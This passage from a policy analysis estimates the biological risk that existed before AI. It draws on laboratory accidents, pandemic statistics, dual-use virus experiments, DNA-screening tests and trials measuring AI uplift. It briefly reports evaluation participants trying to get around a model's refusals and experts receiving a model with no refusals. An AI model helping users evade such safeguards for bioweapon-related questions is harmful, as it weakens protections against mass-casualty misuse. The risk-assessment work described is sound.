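Tucker thought in 1999 that the technical barriers to mass-casualty terrorism were eroding, because equipment and techniques with legitimate uses were spreading and the collapse of the Soviet Union had left experienced weapons scientists looking for work. The feared attack had not happened when ChatGPT appeared, and the Combating Terrorism Center counted only 11 small biological incidents since 2012. That is weak evidence against Tucker, for the same reason that fifty quiet years are weak evidence of safety. The two trends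 he described may also have moved in opposite directions. Laboratory tools kept improving, but the Soviet scientists grew older, and if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that practical skill fades without use, they had probably lost much of theirs by 2022.

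## Laboratory accidents and natural epidemics

Pathogens also harm people without anyone intending it. Laboratory workers catch the diseases they study, bacteria and viruses escape from laboratories into nearby towns, and new diseases pass from animals to people. Bioterrorism caused nine recorded deaths in fifty years. Accidents and natural epidemics have killed far more people, and natural epidemics probably account for nearly all of those deaths.

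### Infections and escapes since 2000

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a search of journals, incident databases and online reports. The search found 309 people who caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died. It also found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of the equipment or building meant to contain it.

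Most of the infections involved fairly ordinary germs. One type of salmonella accounted for half of them, and 109 of those cases came from one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories. Procedural errors, such as mishandling a sample or wearing the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections.

Many of the 16 escapes caused no known infections. The largest began in 2019 in Lanzhou, China, at a factory making animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that also affects people. The factory used expired disinfectant, and contaminated waste gas drifted over the neighbourhood and infected 10,528 people, 34 times as many as all the laboratory-acquired infections in the survey. No deaths were reported. Because this one event dominates the total, an average over the 16 escapes is a poor guide to the next one.

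The United States had 238 of the 309 infections and China had 11, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The survey also missed cases in Canada, which has a national reporting system. It lists three infections there over the whole period, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in the last six years alone. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years seem unlikely to explain the difference, so the earlier search probably missed many cases.

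Calculating an infection rate from a list of accidents requires knowing how many people were at risk. US data on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most strictly, allow a rough estimate. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on. About 10,600 workers had approved access to these agents in 2010. If that number was typical of the period, roughly 1.5 in every 10,000 workers caught an infection each year. These workers were vetted and their laboratories registered, so the rate may be higher elsewhere.

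Longer records are biased toward harmful leaks, because a leak that harmed nobody in 1930 is unlikely to have been recorded. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 leaks since 1901, of which 80% infected people outside the laboratory and 41% killed someone. Those proportions are probably too high for leaks in general.

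Some cases on such lists are also uncertain. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched one that a local laboratory used to prepare diagnostic tests, so many investigators concluded that it had escaped. But the same strain caused more outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it, and the investigators reconsidered. Dhawan and colleagues still include the 1995 epidemic in their list of laboratory outbreaks.

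### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The anthrax outbreak of April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people, is much better established as an accident. Soviet officials tried to hide it by blaming contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the outbreak from a list of compensated families, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews. It identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

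They then mapped where 66 of these patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday 2 April, but seldom during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had been attending military reserve classes inside it, and those classes began that Monday.

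Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak, and later accounts describe a clogged exhaust filter that workers removed and failed to replace. The facility was part of the secret Soviet weapons programme. The government took 13 years to admit to an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city, so a smaller accident at such a site could easily have stayed secret.

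### The influenza of 1977

The danger in Sverdlovsk was limited to people and animals near the release because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Influenza does spread this way, and in May 1977 an H1N1 strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier appeared in northeast China and then spread worldwide. It was nearly identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they circulate, so this one had almost certainly been kept frozen in the intervening decades. It mainly infected people aged 26 or younger, who had not been exposed to the strain before. It was mild, causing about five deaths per 100,000 people, slightly fewer than ordinary seasonal influenza.

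How the H1N1 influenza virus re-emerged in 1977 is still disputed. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a biological weapon possible but unlikely. They also doubt that a single laboratory accident was responsible, because the virus appeared in three places in China almost simultaneously. They favour the explanation that a vaccine trial went wrong. Soviet and Chinese scientists were testing live influenza vaccines around that time, and many samples of the virus had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu also told an American colleague that the virus came from trials involving several thousand military recruits. His account is important but second-hand, and Rozo and Gronvall accept that the available evidence is not enough to settle the question.

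*A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) traces the episode to a 1976 swine influenza outbreak at an American army base. The United States began a mass vaccination programme, and fear of a pandemic led scientists to work with old H1N1 strains again. Burke argues in *Discover* that the virus then escaped by accident in China. Dhawan and colleagues treat an accidental laboratory release as settled.

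Whether the 1977 virus came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory leak matters in the debate over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Critics of that research often cite 1977 as a warning, and Rozo and Gronvall found that the laboratory-accident explanation became more popular as the debate grew. The origin matters less for the baseline, because in either case people trying to protect the public from influenza probably started a worldwide epidemic using 1977 technology.

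### SARS after the epidemic

The natural epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774, according to UN News. It ended in July 2003, but by April 2004 people had caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

The Singapore patient was a student who had handled a sample of a different virus. An expert panel found that SARS virus had contaminated the sample and that the laboratory's strain was nearly identical to the patient's, according to CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection*. In Taipei, a military scientist in a hurry to travel cleaned up a spill without proper protection, then flew to a conference. Neither man infected anyone else.

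The Beijing outbreak spread further, from a graduate student at the National Institute of Virology to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) counted nine cases, including a second researcher at the institute. Investigators later found two more students who had caught the virus there in February, bringing the total to eleven. Dhawan and colleagues therefore count six separate escapes from three laboratories, but Blacksell and colleagues count three, one per laboratory.

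The authorities reported the outbreak on 22 April, about four weeks after the student fell ill, and closed the institute the next day. They quarantined hundreds of people, and no new cases appeared after the end of the month. The WHO statement reprinted in *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004) said that investigators had found no single source or error. Neither of the two researchers then under investigation was known to have worked directly with live SARS virus.

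### The origin of COVID-19

The origin of COVID-19, which has killed at least 20 million people, remains unresolved. In June 2025 a panel of 27 experts convened by the World Health Organization reported that it had not received much of the information it needed, and WHO (2025) kept both spread from animals and a laboratory leak under consideration. The panel's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that most evidence pointed to animals and that a laboratory accident was speculative but impossible to exclude, Capital FM reported. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Nobody has identified an animal that passed the virus to people, and virus traces from the Wuhan market can't show whether infected animals or infected people brought it there. China has not provided hundreds of early viral sequences or details of safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories, according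 to CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. WHO said it had not seen other governments' intelligence reports on the question.

If the disease came from a laboratory leak, that one accident would have killed more people than all other known laboratory accidents combined. The death toll is evidence of how much damage a new contagious disease can do today, wherever the disease came from.

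### How often severe epidemics occur

Natural epidemics have a much longer record than bioterrorism. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* finds between one and five pandemics per century, with an average of three. The average rises from two per century in earlier times to four in the past 300 years, though better record-keeping may explain part of the increase.

Three pandemics per century is roughly a 3% chance per year. To convert this to a decade, start with the 97% chance that a given year has no new pandemic, and multiply it by itself ten times:

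chance of at least one in ten years = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 1 − 0.74 = 26%

The ten-year chance is less than 30% because some decades would have more than one pandemic. Like the earlier calculation for attacks, this one assumes a constant yearly chance and independent years. A yearly chance of 4% gives a ten-year chance of 34%.

Epidemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total, so the size of epidemics matters as much as their number. A simple count treats a pandemic that killed one million people the same as one that killed fifty million. In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and three co-authors compiled a worldwide record going back to 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year relative to the world's population, which makes a seventeenth-century plague comparable with a modern epidemic.

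Their estimate combines the number of epidemics that begin in a typical year with the share that exceed a given intensity. The researchers estimated that share by fitting one curve to epidemics of all intensities and using its upper end, because the record contains too few extreme epidemics to give a reliable share by counting those alone. At the upper end, the share of epidemics above intensity *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−0.7), so epidemics at least ten times as intense are about one-fifth as common.

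Duke University's summary of the study put the chance of a pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19 at about 2% in any year. Eleni Smitham and Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reported a yearly chance of 2.5% to 3.3%, or 22% to 29% per decade, based on simulated outbreaks. These estimates are fairly close given how different the methods were. Marani and his co-authors also warned that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could rise up to threefold in the coming decades because environmental change is bringing more diseases from animals to people.

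Estimates for the most extreme pandemics are much less certain. If a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has a 2% yearly chance, the curve gives a yearly chance of about 0.4%, or 4% per decade, for one at least ten times as intense. That pandemic would be one-fifth as likely but would kill ten times as many people if it lasted equally long, so it would contribute about twice as much to expected deaths. The long-run average therefore depends heavily on the part of the curve with the least data.

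### Comparing AI with accidents and epidemics

These records mainly help estimate the harm per success, the last factor in the risk formula from the first section. COVID-19 shows how many people a contagious disease can kill even with modern medicine, and Sverdlovsk is an example of the harm from a disease that does not spread between people. A future disease could be worse than both.

Laboratory accidents and natural epidemics also give some measure of preparedness for an attack. Hospitals, vaccines and disease surveillance are needed in much the same way whether an outbreak began in an animal, a laboratory or an attack. The four weeks between the Beijing student's illness and the public report are useful for estimating how far a deliberate outbreak might spread before anyone responded.

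We can't use records of laboratory accidents and natural epidemics to estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed. A virus can jump from an animal to a person without anyone having a motive, money or skill. Laboratory workers who infect themselves already have the pathogen, and usually have authorized access to it. A 2% yearly chance of a severe natural pandemic is therefore no evidence that the chance of a deliberate one is 2% or any other particular figure.

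Including natural epidemics in the baseline can also make AI's effect look trivial. A 2% yearly chance of 20 million deaths comes to 400,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose an AI model added 10,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate attacks. Its developer could truthfully say that the model had raised the danger from epidemics by only 2.5%, although 10,000 is more than 50,000 times the yearly average in the terrorism record. If developers use natural epidemics for comparison at all, they should give the added deaths as a number as well as a percentage.

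## Published experiments that built or altered viruses

Published research is better evidence of who could deliberately make a dangerous pathogen than accidents or epidemics are. In the twenty years before ChatGPT, scientists rebuilt or altered several dangerous viruses and published the results, so their work is evidence of what skilled laboratories could do without a general-purpose AI model. Such work is called dual-use research because it has a legitimate purpose but someone could also misuse the results.

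### Poliovirus, 1918 influenza, H5N1 and horsepox

In 2002 Cello, Paul and Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported making working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. The virus killed human cells in the laboratory and paralysed or killed mice. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history from the RAND research institute, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) call the result unsurprising. David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello had worked out the genetic sequence of poliovirus in 1981. Six months later they showed that a DNA copy of its genome could make cells produce the complete virus.

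But Baltimore and Racaniello had started from the virus itself, whereas the Stony Brook group needed only sequence data and DNA that anyone in the field could buy. Locking up samples of a virus was therefore no longer enough to control who could have it. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that the study was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". A public warning also reaches would-be attackers, but this one probably taught governments more than it taught any virologist, since the underlying science was two decades old.

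In 2005, scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The virus was extinct, so nobody could have stolen it or collected it from a patient. Poliovirus still existed in 2002, so a determined person might have obtained it in some other way. The reconstruction therefore added a danger to the world, including the risk of a laboratory accident, while the poliovirus experiment had mostly revealed a danger that already existed. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites the reconstruction as confirmation that people could get around existing safeguards. But the scientists were doing research they intended to publish, so their work seems to be better evidence that the safeguards of the time did not cover this kind of research.

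In the H5N1 experiments of 2011 and 2012, researchers altered an existing bird influenza virus to study changes that affect how easily it spreads. This is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Critics reply that a more contagious virus could escape, or that someone could repeat the work with worse intentions. The experiments matter for the baseline because they show that skilled laboratories could already do more than copy natural viruses.

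Scientists made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, as IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* notes. The work became public in 2017 and drew attention because horsepox is a close relative of smallpox. The US Congress had already made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime in 2004, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, although experts acknowledged then that the task would be very difficult, according to Epstein and colleagues. The horsepox work made synthetic smallpox less hypothetical, but it was done in an expert laboratory and produced a relative of smallpox rather than smallpox itself.

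The 2004 law also shows how hard it is to write rules about genetic sequences. It covers any virus that shares at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably includes the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that they could unwittingly help someone commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 a federal biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

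A government can't withdraw a result that other scientists have read, even if it stops funding the research. All four experiments therefore belong to the pre-AI baseline, whether or not they should have been published.

### What an expert's success proves

A successful experiment shows that a task is possible for people with that team's skill, equipment and time. It doesn't show how often experts would succeed, because journals rarely publish failed attempts. It is an even less reliable guide to an attacker's chances, because an attacker would have to work in secret.

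The difficulty of a task also changes with time. Scientists can now make much longer stretches of DNA than they could a few decades ago, and some laboratories have desktop machines that print it. A result that needed leading specialists in 2002 may have needed only competent ones by 2022. No single success, including the poliovirus experiment, can show how much the difficulty had changed.

*AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines who could cause biological harm without AI as of autumn 2023. It considers people with little or no scientific knowledge separately from people who understand research techniques.

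Batalis finds that information is not much of a barrier for novices. American high-school courses teach basic genetic engineering, and universities and equipment makers put introductory lessons online. More than 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which students design and build biological systems. But some of these sources teach only theory, and Batalis concludes that producing a pathogen or toxin also depends on practical success in the laboratory. A novice is more likely to attempt a known agent than a new one, which would require a deeper understanding of virology and immunology.

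Batalis judges that trained scientists can produce and modify known pathogens using the published literature and their own experience. Researchers have done gain-of-function work for decades, and scientific papers describe methods in detail so that other laboratories can reproduce the results.

This seems to contradict Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who holds that a paper contains only a fraction of what its authors know. Both views can be true if the reader already works in the field and has the tacit knowledge that the paper leaves out. People between the novice and the virologist, such as a biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory but never with viruses, are harder to assess. The published experiments and CSET's two categories provide little information about them, and such people far outnumber virologists.

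Batalis also writes that novices and experts alike can cause biological harm without AI. But "harm" covers everything from a small quantity of a toxin to a contagious virus, so that sentence and the 1918 reconstruction together don't show that a novice could have made pandemic influenza in 2022.

An invented example shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose that the world has 10,000 specialists and 10 million people with a little scientific training, and that one person in a million in each group tries to make a dangerous virus each year. If half the specialists' attempts succeed, and one in 10,000 of the others', the expected numbers are:

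specialists: 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 0.005 successes a year, or one every 200 years

others: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 successes a year, or one every 1,000 years

The specialists account for most of the danger. If a new tool raised the larger group's chance of success to one in 100 but did not help the specialists, the larger group would succeed once a decade on average, 20 times as often as the specialists. Published experiments are evidence only about the specialists' chance of success, which the tool would not change. The change in risk depends on the larger group's chance of success with and without the tool, which researchers have to measure by testing novices.

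The assumption that one person in a million tries is just as important. Batalis points out that a chatbot could lead more people to try even if it gave no useful help, because those who had thought biological weapons were out of their reach might change their minds. News that a laboratory has built a virus from a computer file may also encourage people who have no chance of repeating the experiment.

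### Whether suppliers notice dangerous orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually has to obtain DNA, so companies that synthesize DNA could stop an attack early by screening orders and customers. Two well-known tests suggest that this screening was unreliable before AI became generally available.

In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. The fragment was 78 letters long, while the virus's full genome has about 185,000. The reporter had consulted scientists to minimize the hazard. The newspaper found that many companies did not screen their orders, or screened them only some of the time. Some biosecurity specialists replied that buying a short piece of DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, as Epstein and colleagues note. The purchase still embarrassed the industry and led to calls for stricter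 regulation.

In the more recent and much larger test, Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus and genetic material for the toxin ricin. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 filled the orders. According to an opinion article in DC Journal, two graduate students carried out the experiment under FBI oversight. The University of Nebraska Medical Center quotes the experimenters as concluding that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt calls getting such material surprisingly easy, even from companies that check for hazardous sequences.

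Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen customers and orders. Twelve of the 13 (92%) shipped, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers (96%). One refusal in each group is too few to show whether membership made a difference, but the result suggests that the consortium's standards were not enough to stop this kind of order.

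The test took place almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but it measured the companies' checks, not the help a chatbot could give a buyer, so it is reasonable evidence about the situation before AI. It covers only one step, since the students did not build a virus. The FBI also knew about the orders, so the test can't show whether investigators would have noticed a real buyer afterwards.

If nearly every supplier would have shipped the material, screening can't be the main reason that nobody carried out an attack with a synthetic virus. More likely, very few people tried, and the laboratory work was too hard for those who did.

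In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter, which the think tank helped to organise. The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, because a firm that pays for careful checks has to compete with firms that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could also gain from rules that keep competitors out, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

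### Screening rules in 2026

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, was one of the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens, and a person had to follow up any significant match. Such checks were expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They dropped the idea within months after criticism, and both helped found the consortium that November.

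The federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government set compulsory standards and require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update and didn't require a new regulator. They published it in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The funding requirement came only in 2024, in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote under President Biden's executive order on AI.

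The first stage of that framework, planned for April 2025, covered DNA sequences of 200 letters or more, and a stricter stage was to follow in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. President Trump withdrew the AI order and, in May 2025, told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their list includes letters, reports and bills that Congress has not passed, so it is a better measure of political attention than of regulation.

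The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop DNA printers must block any job that approved software has not authorised. A researcher's institution can lose its funding for a violation and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

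Most of this is not yet in force. Scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have until 13 July 2027 to switch to certified suppliers of DNA and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for DNA printers, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. Until those dates, NIH's older requirements apply.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes specialists who mostly welcomed the policy but doubted that it was enough. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for its new duties. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen, and would put more resources into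 vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The policy's biggest limitation is that it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers. A law would also be harder for a later president to reverse than an executive policy, as the fate of the 2024 framework suggests.

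Few other places have binding rules, as Mehta and Hopkins's survey shows:

| Place | Rule on DNA screening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| Britain | Guidance for suppliers and users | Published in October 2024, voluntary |
| European Union | Screening by every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
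| New Zealand | Compulsory screening as part of a wider law on gene technology | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national rule, but large suppliers such as BGI say they follow the consortium's standards | Voluntary |

American rules can affect other countries, since foreign suppliers have to follow them to keep their American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That estimate assumes a rule for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only part of that market, so its effect is probably smaller.

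If the new rules work, an attacker without AI will find it harder to get DNA in 2028 than in 2022, so comparisons between those years will have to allow for the change.

### Rules for dual-use research

Screening is meant to control who can get the materials, but governments can also restrict the research itself. In 2014, after the H5N1 experiments, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies. It ended the pause in 2017, and in 2024 it issued a policy for overseeing both dual-use research and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

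President Trump's order of May 2025 reversed this approach. It required NIH and other agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved a permanent replacement for the 2024 rules. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises the new policy, which prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain work with foreign partners. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project is outside the prohibited categories before it can go ahead.

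虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over new American rules on high-risk pathogen research, describes seven prohibited kinds of research. They include work that could make a pathogen more contagious or better able to escape the immune system, which is the kind of concern the H5N1 experiments raised. The rules also ban reviving extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror life", still hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Earlier American rules covered only certain pathogens, such as those with pandemic potential, but the new policy appears to cover all pathogens.

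Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, said that the policy could be too lax or too severe, depending on how officials apply it. Gronvall said that it would have a chilling effect on all research into infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that it would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against bioterrorism.

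The projects already suspended give the critics some support. 虎嗅网 reports that agencies halted 40 in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. Some of the others dealt with antibodies. If these projects are typical of the work the rules stop, the rules could do a fair amount of damage to medicine while preventing few experiments like the ones on H5N1. But these suspensions came before the 2026 policy, and the review board it creates might decide differently. In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the agency was working with the rest of the government to put the policy into effect. Projects that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until it sets its own requirements.

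As with DNA screening, the prohibition applies only to federal money. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Under the policy, a working group will consider whether to propose regulations or laws for private research.

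## Biology trials whose control groups had no AI

Researchers have to test untrained people directly, because experiments by virologists can't show how well an untrained person would do. They run most of these tests to measure how much an AI model helps. They usually assign participants at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model.

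The internet-only group is there for comparison, but its result also measures the baseline. The AI groups' results are mostly out of date because newer models outperform every model in the trials below, while what people can do without AI has probably changed much less.

### A classroom exercise without a control group

In 2023, Soice and colleagues had three groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would put pandemic-capable pathogens within reach of many more people, including some with almost no laboratory experience. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, objected that the exercise lacked a critical baseline because it did not compare the chatbots with other sources such as the internet.

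The objection doesn't prove the conclusion wrong. Students with only a search engine might have found nothing useful, in which case the chatbots made a large difference, or they might have found the same material in an afternoon. The exercise is equally consistent with both possibilities, so it is evidence of what people could get from a chatbot in 2023 but not of how much risk the chatbot added.

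### Attack plans and written answers

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared attack planning with and without AI. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

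Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them judging the biology and half the practical operation. Each plan's final score was the geometric mean of its biology and operations scores, which is the square root of their product. Because an attack needs both, a plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

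The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. No plan in either group reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

These numbers measure the baseline poorly because the control average comes from only four plans. Their scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and if we treat the four teams as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 2.6 to 4.5. Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than which tools it had. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of biology or AI, which scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. Another extra team, skilled with language models, got the highest score, 5.24. It had fewer graders and skipped a discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores, but the researchers credited its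 result mostly to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4. All participants answered five written questions about different stages of making a biological weapon. They had up to five hours, and most finished in about three.

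GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. The experts had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get around its refusals, so the two gains are a poor guide to whether AI helps experts more than students.

OpenAI did not count either gain as statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons it made. Someone who runs twenty tests at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so statisticians demand stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics thought the correction inappropriate. OpenAI itself points out that missing a real danger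 in this field may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The most useful finding for the baseline in OpenAI's GPT-4 study is that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected. Since bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck. That fits the historical record, but a shortage of people who want to attack would explain the rarity just as well.

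Walsh also thought both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack, and OpenAI described the effect of GPT-4 on "biological threat creation", but the participants had only made plans or looked up information.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence imitating the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants had safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions or teacher.

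In the internet-only group, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed the core sequence, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the group that also had the leading models of the time. The internet-only group's rate is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the baseline for novices, but because it rests on only five successes, its 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 15%.

The researchers had planned for a control rate of 18.8% and expected AI to raise it to about 40%, but neither assumption held. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

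Some results suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the control group reached the step. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or a slightly harmful one.

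The control group's results on individual tasks bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge. In the internet-only group, 55% kept human cells alive in a dish, a skill thought to be hard to learn without a mentor, compared with 69% of the group with AI. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the researchers had expected. So beginners can learn some laboratory skills from the internet, but the internet alone is not enough. Both groups rated YouTube, which long predates ChatGPT, as their most helpful resource.

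Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a smaller trial, a 2024 pilot in which eight beginners carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no benefit from the model, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The evidence is weak because the pilot was so small and covered only basic procedures. The later trial supports Anthropic's interpretation for cell culture but not for the full sequence.

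### Control groups in newer written trials

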